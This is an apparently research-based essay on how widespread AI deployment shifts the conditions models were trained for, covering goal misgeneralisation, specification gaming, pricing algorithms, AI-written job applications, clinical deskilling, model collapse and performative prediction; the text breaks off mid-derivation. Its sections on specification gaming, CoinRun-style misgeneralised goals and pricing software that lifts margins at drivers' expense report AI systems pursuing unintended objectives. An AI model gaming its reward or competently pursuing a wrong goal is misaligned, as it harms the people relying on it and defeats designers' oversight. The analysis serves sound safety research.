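# How widespread AI deployment changes the conditions AI systems were trained for

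## The argument and the terms it uses

A machine-learning system learns from a record of past cases, such as old loan applications or traffic data, and tends to work well as long as current conditions resemble those in the record. But using the system can change conditions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank then charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. The model had learned how borrowers behave under the bank's earlier loan terms, but its use changed those terms for some borrowers.

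If AI systems come to do much of an economy's lending, hiring, trading and writing, they could change its prices, its institutions and the data it produces. Each system would then be working in a world that its training data no longer describes. One worry is that the systems would get worse at their jobs. A less obvious worry, which several AI safety researchers have taken up, is that they would remain competent but pursue the wrong goals. Judging whether the second worry deserves more attention requires a few terms, some of which are easy to confuse.

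### Changes in the data

The training distribution is the range of situations in the data or environments a system learned from, and how often each one occurs there. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use. For a system that predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$, let $P(x, y)$ be how often each pair occurs. A shift occurs when $P(x, y)$ differs between training and use. Because $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the shift can come from a change in $P(x)$, $P(y \mid x)$, or both.

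A change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, is a covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. A change in $P(y \mid x)$, what a given input implies about the outcome, is a concept shift. For example, the bank's borrowers now default more often than earlier borrowers with the same salary and credit history, because they pay a higher interest rate. The applicants may look the same as before, in which case checking only the inputs would miss the shift. The two shifts often happen together. High rates might drive careful borrowers to another bank (covariate shift) while making repayment harder for those who stay (concept shift).

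Neither kind of shift is itself a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, stresses that no general rule links the size of a shift to the harm it does. The harm depends on which features changed and whether the system relied on them to behave well. The loan model could keep working after a complete redesign of the banknotes but fail after a modest change in what a steady job implies about next year's income.

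### Proxies and failures

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want because the two usually go together. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of language models, which developers train to predict the next word of a text as a stand-in for giving a sensible answer to whatever someone types. In that case the designers chose the proxy. A proxy can also arise unintentionally, when designers reward exactly what they want but training produces a system aimed at something that merely accompanied it.

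Misspecification is a fault in the designers' proxy, where the reward or feedback in training favours behaviour that the designers do not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), writing for the AI company DeepMind, call the resulting behaviour specification gaming. They compare it to a student who earns marks for correct homework and copies the answers from a classmate.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues a different goal in new conditions, one that also fitted the feedback. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which describes an agent trained on a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent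 still dodged obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin.

A capability failure is simpler, since the system stops being competent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could navigate a three-dimensional landscape but got stuck near the top of the map when its view was turned upside down. An agent in that state usually scores about zero, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can score far below zero, because its skills take it to places a stuck agent would never reach. This difference is a large part of why researchers separate the two kinds of failure.

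Shah and colleagues try to define a machine's "goal" without assuming that the machine has a mind. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. They call a system capable of a task if it could learn to perform the task well with little tuning (a few examples or a short round of extra training) compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralisation then requires three conditions in the new setting: the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

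Langosco and colleagues use a more statistical definition. They ask whether an agent's path is better explained by supposing that it maximises some reward or that it is a "device", a fixed rule with no objective. If the first explanation is better and the agent still earns little of the reward it was trained on, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. This definition does not require that the agent could have pursued the intended goal, so it includes some cases that Shah and colleagues would classify as capability failures.

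### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Shah and colleagues show where each fault lies using a scheme from Ortega and co-workers, which distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want. The design objective is what they actually build the system with, which in practice is the reward or scoring rule. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system then does.

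A bank that trains an agent to grant loans ideally wants credit to go to people who can carry the debt. The design objective rewards the agent for each loan that is repaid, which seems to match that aim. In the years the training data cover, people with salaried jobs repaid and most others did not, so an agent that picks good borrowers and one that picks salaried borrowers would have earned nearly the same reward. Software might then take over much office work, so that a salary no longer predicts repayment. If the agent keeps lending to salaried people, while still reading payslips and pricing loans as expertly as before, its behaviour reveals an objective that differs from the design objective. A gap between design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralisation, which some authors call inner misalignment.

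If the bank had rewarded the agent for each loan signed, an agent that signed up everyone it could would be doing what its feedback approved. The problem would then be misspecification, or outer misalignment, which is a gap between the ideal objective and the one the designers specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur in one system, when the designers specify the goal imperfectly and even that imperfect goal then generalises badly.

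Shah and colleagues tie goals to settings, so a system's behaviour does not reveal a single objective. In the training years, "lend to good borrowers" and "lend to the salaried" both describe the agent correctly, and the two goals lead to different loans only after the economy changes. Under the paper's capability condition, the agent's old habit counts as a misgeneralised goal if a short round of extra training would enable it to pick good borrowers in the new economy. If it would have to learn lending again almost from scratch, it lacks the skill, and the same bad loans count as a capability failure.

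### Who causes the shift

The discussion so far applies whatever the source of the change, but an argument about the effects of deploying AI needs to distinguish at least three cases by source.

A system may cause the shift itself. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. "Self-induced distribution shift" means the same thing. Their main example is a news recommender. Inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which changes who the readers are. Repeated exposure to a false story may make it more believable to those who remain, which changes what they click on. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. A good collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.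 A system can also cause a shift without changing how the world works. In one of Shah and colleagues' small simulated worlds, an agent cleared the area of monsters and was then in a monster-free world, which it had hardly met in training, though the rules of the game had not changed.

A collective shift is a change that many systems cause together, with each causing only a small part. Suppose that five hundred banks each adopt a lending agent, and that together the agents change who can start a business, what a salary is worth as security and how applicants write their applications. Nearly all of the change that each agent encounters comes from the other 499, so the change would continue if any one bank withdrew its agent.

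Collective shift is hard to analyze with tools that researchers built for single systems. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the deployed model determines the data distribution, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. That may be reasonable for a dominant lender, but it fails for one bank among five hundred, whose applicants could change even if the bank kept the same model for five years. Testing systems one at a time has a related weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that a system may work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm across its network.

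Finally, some shocks have causes other than AI. A crash predictor trained on summer data will eventually have to make predictions in snow, whoever deploys it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before COVID-19, when she met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps trying to book tables. This is goal misgeneralisation, but AI did not cause the shift. Such examples illustrate how goals generalise, but they leave open whether deployment itself produces the changes that expose a wrong goal. In practice the cases can overlap, since an outside shock may disrupt a few automated systems whose reactions then disrupt the rest.

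### From scattered ideas to numbered premises

Several works contain parts of the argument, but none lays out the whole in order. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a society that hands more and more decisions to systems that optimise measurable proxies. For a while people notice and fix proxies that go wrong, but eventually the whole system becomes too complex for them to keep up. He also sketched a faster failure, in which a local shock pushes some automated systems away from their training distribution and their failures push others away from theirs. He did not claim that any of these ideas were new. In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical framework for predictions that change what they predict. It is built on a function that maps the deployed model to the resulting data. The same year, Krueger and colleagues asked when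 a learning algorithm will start to exploit the shifts it causes. Shah and colleagues later connected goal misgeneralisation to shifts that agents cause. They also observed that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as clean water being cheap in rich countries and no world war being under way, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

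1. Mass deployment of AI systems changes markets, institutions and data.
2. Several goals fit the feedback that the systems received in training, and those goals come apart in the changed world.
3. The systems' capabilities survive the change better than their goals do.
4. Correction arrives too late.
5. Therefore goal misgeneralisation becomes the dominant long-run failure.

Premise 1 is empirical. Prices, institutions and data either change under mass deployment or they do not, and one can look.

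Premise 2 makes two claims. The first, that more than one goal will fit a limited stock of feedback, is close to a point of logic. The second, that those goals will lead to different behaviour in the world that AI deployment brings about, depends on what that world is like. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall more than some amount $C$ short of the best possible result for the true goal. In a non-distinguishing situation, perfect pursuit of the proxy is also perfect pursuit of the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of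 distinguishing situations in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment. A "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" is one where $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, and the dangerous version has $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one. In the lending example, $\alpha$ is the share of past cases in which salary and soundness diverged. The premise requires this share to be much higher in deployment, and a change that did not affect the share would be harmless in this respect, however large the change was.

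Premise 3 is also empirical, but it depends more on how its terms are defined than the first premise does, since Shah and colleagues describe their own definition of a capability as provisional. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended goal during training but diverges from it afterwards. They think both conditions are common and that neither guarantees goal misgeneralisation. Whether it occurs also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given model and training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

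Premise 4 compares the speed of the change with the speed of the repair. Both are measurable in principle, but the premise still needs a standard for "too late". If a bank catches its agent's bad habit after one quarter, it has lost some money, and whether that is too late depends on what the bank can no longer undo.

The conclusion depends on definitions more than any of the premises do. "Dominant" might mean most frequent or most harmful, and these could pick out different failures. "Correct feedback" is harder to define. The bank rewarded the agent for repaid loans, and that reward was correct for every loan in the record. If that is all correctness requires, the agent that keeps favouring salaried borrowers has misgeneralised. If the feedback should also have covered the later economy, one could say that the bank misspecified what it wanted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the difficulty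 by assuming that the reward stays reliable in the distinguishing situations, though they grant that real reward functions may go wrong in exactly those situations. The question arises again each time a deployed system retrains, because its feedback then comes from the changed world and may itself be wrong.

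## How AI use changes markets, institutions and data

The premise that mass deployment changes markets, institutions and data is the easiest part of the argument to check, because AI tools have already spread through a few settings that keep detailed records. German petrol stations must disclose their prices. A large online labour platform stores every job application and the clicks that went into it. Four Polish clinics counted what their doctors found before and after they started using a detection tool.

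Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that we should expect conditions to change after an AI system is deployed, because the people, organisations and other algorithms around it all adapt to it. They also make the stronger claim that exploiting old regularities is "self-undermining", because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt and the sooner the pattern disappears. They support this claim with argument rather than measurement, and some measured cases fit it better than others.

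### Petrol prices

A petrol station's gain from a price cut depends on how long its rivals take to match it. If the station across the road takes half a day to notice, the cut brings in half a day of extra customers, but if it follows within minutes, the cut mostly loses money and both stations do better by keeping prices high.

According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), pricing software that learns from past prices, sales and costs became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Because the stations' prices are public, the software can track every rival continuously. Its developers say that most customers let it run without human intervention.

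Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured the effect on margins. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from four measures of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to a rival's change, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software's sellers were promoting it.

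A second problem is that stations choose whether to adopt. An owner who expects business to improve may be more likely to buy software, and margins at that station would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. The results would be misleading if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time.

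Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, put the average rise in margins at roughly 15%. The rise appeared only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and they then rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors found a similar pattern but estimated smaller increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

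The comparison with isolated stations suggests that the rise in margins came from how rivals interact, not just from better demand forecasting, which would also benefit a station with no rivals. The stations' reactions to price changes support this explanation. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a rise. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company broke competition law, and they cannot tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program.

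This is mainly a concept shift, because the same price cut in the same conditions came to earn less. There was probably some covariate shift as well, since the low prices of earlier years became rarer. The case is also a small real example of a collective shift. A trial at one station in a two-station market would have shown no effect on margins, because the effect appeared only when the rival adopted too.

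This example fits the "self-undermining" claim poorly, though, because it shows that systems can greatly change their environment without being damaged by the change. The stations' software adapted to other software, and the resulting pattern made the stations more money at drivers' expense.

### Job applications

Employers who cannot observe a worker's ability look for something that usually accompanies it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an act that takes time, effort or money can signal ability. If able workers find the act easier, they are more likely than others to perform it, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability even when it produces nothing of value. For example, a cover letter written for a particular job takes time, but less for a worker who understands the job.

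Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether letters worked this way on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform introduced its own tool, which drafts a proposal with one click. Employers cannot see which applicants used it.

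The researchers measured how well a proposal fitted a job by having a language model grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the goal of the task. They gave double weight to the five criteria about tailoring, and scored those five as zero if the worker had copied the text almost unchanged from another application. The scale ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job post to submitting the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

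In those years, a proposal one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67, on bids that averaged about $150. Employers had good reason to prefer better proposals, because among the workers they hired, each extra point on the scale went with a 1.74 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen to $14.85, and the link with five-star work had disappeared, with an estimate of −0.01 percentage points for each extra point. The later sample is smaller, with 1,659 hires against 8,185, but its margin of error is only about half a percentage point either way, so an effect as large as the earlier one would have shown up.

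Both kinds of shift occurred. The mix of letters changed (covariate shift). The average score rose from 5.16 to 7.50, and letters written with the platform's tool averaged 11.88. What a given score implied about the worker also changed (concept shift). Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell the letters apart, but the differences were no longer informative about the workers.

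In 2024, workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to do five-star work, by nearly as much as before. But among proposals written with the tool, those that took more time tended to score lower, so the letter no longer identified careful workers. A hiring program trained on applications from 2021 would have learned to favour tailored letters. In 2024 it would have received far more of them, and favouring them would not have helped it choose better workers.

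This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed on the platform in those years. Applications per job roughly doubled, and more of them came from newcomers. Also, only hired workers have job ratings. The best evidence that AI was responsible is the timing. Galdin and Silbert compare each worker's applications with that worker's earlier ones and find that scores were stable until ChatGPT's release and jumped when the platform introduced its tool.

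*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to an experiment on the same platform. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the study compares how applications changed for workers with and without access. It uses eight months of data from two job categories, internet marketing and the web-programming language PHP, and a simpler measure of tailoring based on shared keywords. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance that an employer would start a conversation by 3.56 percentage points, on a base of about 7%, though that estimate is less certain. The gain from access faded after two months, even though the letters stayed as tailored as before. Employers had apparently started to discount the letters, which fits the "self-undermining" claim well.

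Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and getting a conversation fell by 51%, and the link with getting an offer fell by 79%. Both figures are again before-and-after comparisons, because every employer faced the new letters at once. The tool wrote only 17% of all letters in the sample, but a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how that could produce such a large fall. Suppose that one letter in ten used to be closely tailored, always by someone who had made the effort, and that 17% of applicants then let a tool tailor theirs, whatever their ability. Tailored letters would make up about 25% of all letters (the 17%, plus a tenth of the other 83%), and only a third of them would reflect any effort. Employers who could not tell which third would have to discount them all. Some workers were probably also using general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, which the platform's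 records do not show.

Employers turned to other evidence. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's rank on the platform, which depends on past reviews, became about 5% more predictive of getting a conversation with an employer, though no more predictive of an offer. This favours established workers over newcomers. It also changes the data, so a model trained on the earlier period would give reviews too little weight.

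To estimate the harm from losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once workers competed mainly on price. The simulation treats letters as worthless, whereas employers in the real market of 2024 still gave them some weight. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of hiring or job completion after the tool arrived, which suggests that this kind of shift can alter who gets the work without showing up in the totals.

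Both studies use Freelancer.com, so they are not independent evidence. *Labor market signals* (2026), a separate study of cover letters, also concludes that language models make letters less informative. It found that the models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models placed more value on good letters written by people.

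In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, however, Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can flatten the differences between applicants under some conditions and reveal skill more sharply under others. If the most able workers also got the most out of the tool, its spread would make cover letters more informative. There is slight evidence of this on Freelancer.com. Most workers there sent the tool's draft with little or no editing, but those who had written well before the tool was available tended to edit for longer, and applications with more editing won more offers. Time spent editing might become the new effort that sets applicants apart, at least until a tool can imitate that too.

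Strategic classification is the study of how people change their behaviour to suit a decision rule. On Freelancer.com, the tool reduced the effort this takes to almost nothing for everyone who had access.

### Clinical skill and training labels

A tool can also change the people who work with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of these doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

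The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI system was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the system off. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

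The cause of the drop is uncertain because doctors were not randomly assigned to use the system and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find less, and patients from the waiting list might have had less to find. With the system on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one might expect the system to bring them back to the old rate or above it. The figures fit a loss of skill that the system partly offset, but also a change in patients or workload that affected all the examinations.

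Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' abilities would hardly change on their own over so short a period, and the same reasoning makes lasting deskilling less likely. A drop in attention is more plausible. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to prompts become less focused and less motivated without them, and they cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

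van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, accept the result but describe it as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, such as hidden folds of the bowel or the choice of treatment. They think this becomes unsafe only when clinics fail to preserve the skills they need for when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply printed beside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

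In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 examinations on patient characteristics. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that unaided detection did not decline, unlike in the Polish study, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, since the Polish study included none. On present evidence, loss of clinical skill is possible but not established.

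If relying on AI makes doctors worse at catching its mistakes, it could also make the data less reliable. Trivedi and colleagues describe a possible future for radiology in which doctors mostly confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI then learns from these confirmations. Nobody has measured this loop in a clinic, but suppose that 1,000 growths are present and the AI marks 800 of them. If doctors look carefully and find half of the remaining 200, the record holds 900 growths and the AI appears to have caught 89% of them. If they become less attentive and find only a quarter of the remaining 200, the record holds 850 and the AI appears to have caught 94%. The AI's true rate is 80% in both cases, but its measured rate rises because doctors find fewer of the growths it missed.

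The images and the disease are the same as before, but certain images are now labelled healthy in the training data. A system that retrains on these labels learns from a concept shift that exists in the records but not in patients. Its feedback is also wrong, so this case does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires correct feedback.

### Models trained on model output

Text and images that models produce can enter the training data of later models directly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described how rare cases can then gradually disappear from the data, because each generation of models reproduces common cases well and rare ones poorly. They called this model collapse and reported it in both language models and simple statistical models.

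A normal distribution is enough to show the mechanism. We draw $n$ values from one with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. We then draw $n$ values from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones, and repeat the fit.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the sampled values from their own mean. The sample mean always sits a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so this average comes out slightly too small. In expectation it is smaller by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. The next generation starts from the smaller value and loses the same fraction again, so after $t$ generations

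$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

With $n = 100$ and $t = 100$ this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original variance. The tails shrink far more than the variance. If the centre had not moved, values more than three original standard deviations from it would occur about once in 1.4 million draws, compared with about once in 370 originally.

The centre moves as well. Each generation's mean differs from the last by a random amount with expected square $\sigma_t^2/n$, and nothing pulls it back. Adding these steps gives an expected squared drift of

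$$\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t\right]\sigma_0^2,$$

which is exactly what the variance has lost. After 100 generations the model describes a narrower range of cases, typically centred about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it should be.

The 37% is an average over many possible runs. A typical run is left with only about 13%, but a few lucky runs keep a large variance and pull the average up. Correcting the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks towards zero. In both cases, the typical run falls below the average because random losses and gains multiply from one generation to the next.

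The prediction of model collapse assumes that each generation of models is trained without any of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new training text is usually added to the old. They showed that the error then stays below a fixed bound, however many generations follow.

The bell curve shows why. If each generation keeps all the earlier data, including the original $n$ values, and adds $n$ new ones from the latest model, the $k$-th fit uses $kn$ values, and the newest batch is only a $k$-th of them. By the same calculation as before, the $k$-th fit multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/(nk^2)$ instead of $1 - 1/n$. Because $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the total expected loss can never exceed $\pi^2/(6n)$ of the original variance. With $n = 100$, that limit is about 1.6%, so on average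 the model keeps roughly 98% of its variance however many generations follow, even though only one value in a hundred is real by the 100th fit.

Developers can avoid collapse by keeping their old data, and the alarming version of the result assumes that they discard it, which they have good reason not to do. But both calculations measure error against the original distribution, as if the world had stayed the same and only the data had deteriorated. If the world has changed, old data can make a model less accurate. On Freelancer.com, for example, a model trained on the applications of 2021 and 2024 together would go on treating a tailored letter as some evidence of good work. Developers who face both problems have to compromise, because keeping old data guards against collapse but giving it less weight helps a model follow a changing world.

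The amount of AI-written text already on the web is hard to measure. Cui and colleagues describe the tools for detecting it as error-prone and unreliable, and those errors carry over into any estimate based on them. Freelancer.com is a rare exception because the platform logged each use of its own AI writing tool, but the logs don't include text that workers drafted in ChatGPT and pasted in.

### How far adoption has gone

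All these effects appeared while adoption was partial. About a fifth of German stations showed signs of using the pricing software. On Freelancer.com, 62% of workers with access to the writing tool tried it at least once, but it produced 17% of the letters in one study and 14% of the applications in the other. After the Polish centres introduced the AI, it was on for 734 of the 1,382 examinations the study counted.

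The size of the effect did not follow the level of adoption in any simple way. In a two-station market, margins did not change with one adopter but rose sharply with two. Where a tool wrote a sixth of the letters, the letters' influence on who got a conversation halved. Nobody can therefore extrapolate from these results to an economy run mostly by AI. A national adoption rate would not help much either, since it counts a company that drafts its e-mails with a chatbot the same as one that lets software set all its prices.

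In most of these cases, people were also still on the other side of the transaction, and some adjusted quickly. Employers seem to have started discounting tailored letters after about two months. If software had been reading the applications, the adjustment would have depended on when someone retrained it and whether the new training data recorded how well the hired workers had done. The petrol market is the closest example here of software responding to software. It settled into a stable pattern that benefited the stations, but it is only one market, with one product and public prices.

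The effects of AI become harder to measure as adoption spreads. Cui and colleagues point out that a worker who gains an AI tool takes jobs from workers who lack it, so the comparison group is affected too. Researchers can still measure the effects when most of a market is unaffected. If nearly every firm used AI, no unaffected group would remain, and researchers could only compare with the past, when much else was different.

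Finally, the studies measured changes in the surroundings of AI systems, but none followed a system that had learned its task before the change and kept the same goal after it. They make the first premise credible for particular relationships in particular markets: what a price cut earns, or what a good letter implies. The hiring program trained on 2021 applications is hypothetical, and no amount of data about letters can settle whether it would have failed by becoming incompetent or by competently choosing the wrong people.

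## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

Long before machine learning, economists asked whether anyone can accurately forecast the behavior of people who read the forecast. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that this is impossible because a forecast published with enough authority changes what firms and households do, and so changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses his argument alongside the 1954 replies from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections.

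A forecaster can allow for the way people react to a published forecast. Suppose that a candidate would win 53% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but that a forecast above 50% makes the candidate's supporters complacent, so that the vote falls by half a point for each point above 50%. A forecast of 53% would then produce a vote of 51.5%, but a forecast of 52% would produce a vote of 52%. A forecast that matches the result always exists if the result varies continuously with the forecast. At a forecast of 0% the vote can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

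The best-known later warning is the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated from past data can break down once policy relies on it, because people's past behaviour depended on the policies they expected at the time. Past data might show, for instance, that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a central bank then raises inflation on purpose, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment may not fall. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats the problem of predicting outcomes that respond to predictions as central to this critique.

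Goodhart's law is a related idea, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. They argue that performative prediction is more than a repackaging of the law, because an environment can respond to a prediction without anyone manipulating a measure. For example, drivers crowd onto the route that an app calls fastest because they want to get home. The response can also make a prediction more accurate, as when a video site recommends a film and people watch it because it was recommended.

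### The distribution map

Standard theory assumes that a model's examples all come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a function, the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on an example $z = (x, y)$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

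$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The parameters appear twice in this formula, once in the data and once in the loss, and this leads to two different ideas of a good model. A performatively optimal model, $\theta_{PO}$, has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

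$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

In the second definition, the data stay fixed at $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})$ while the candidate models vary. A company can therefore check stability by refitting the model to the data it already has and seeing whether the model changes. It can't check optimality this way, because its data don't show how people would have responded to a model it never deployed.

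Most companies respond to a shift by retraining on recent data. The idealised version is repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the exact best fit to the data produced by the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure, since $G(\theta_{PS}) = \theta_{PS}$.

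### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a simple bank. Let $x = 1$ for applicants with a salary and $x = -1$ for everyone else, and let $y = 1$ if the applicant repays. The model forecasts a repayment chance of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta x$, and the true chance is

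$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x.$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference a salary makes by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback, which again works through the interest rate. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a bank forecast a 50% chance of repayment for everyone ($\theta = 0$), 70% of salaried borrowers and 30% of the others would repay.

With squared error as the loss, the best fit to data produced by a model $\theta$ is $G(\theta) = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. Retraining from 0 gives 0.20, then 0.24, then 0.248, and the remaining distance to 0.25 shrinks to a fifth each time. The stable value is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. To find the optimal value, we write out the performative risk,

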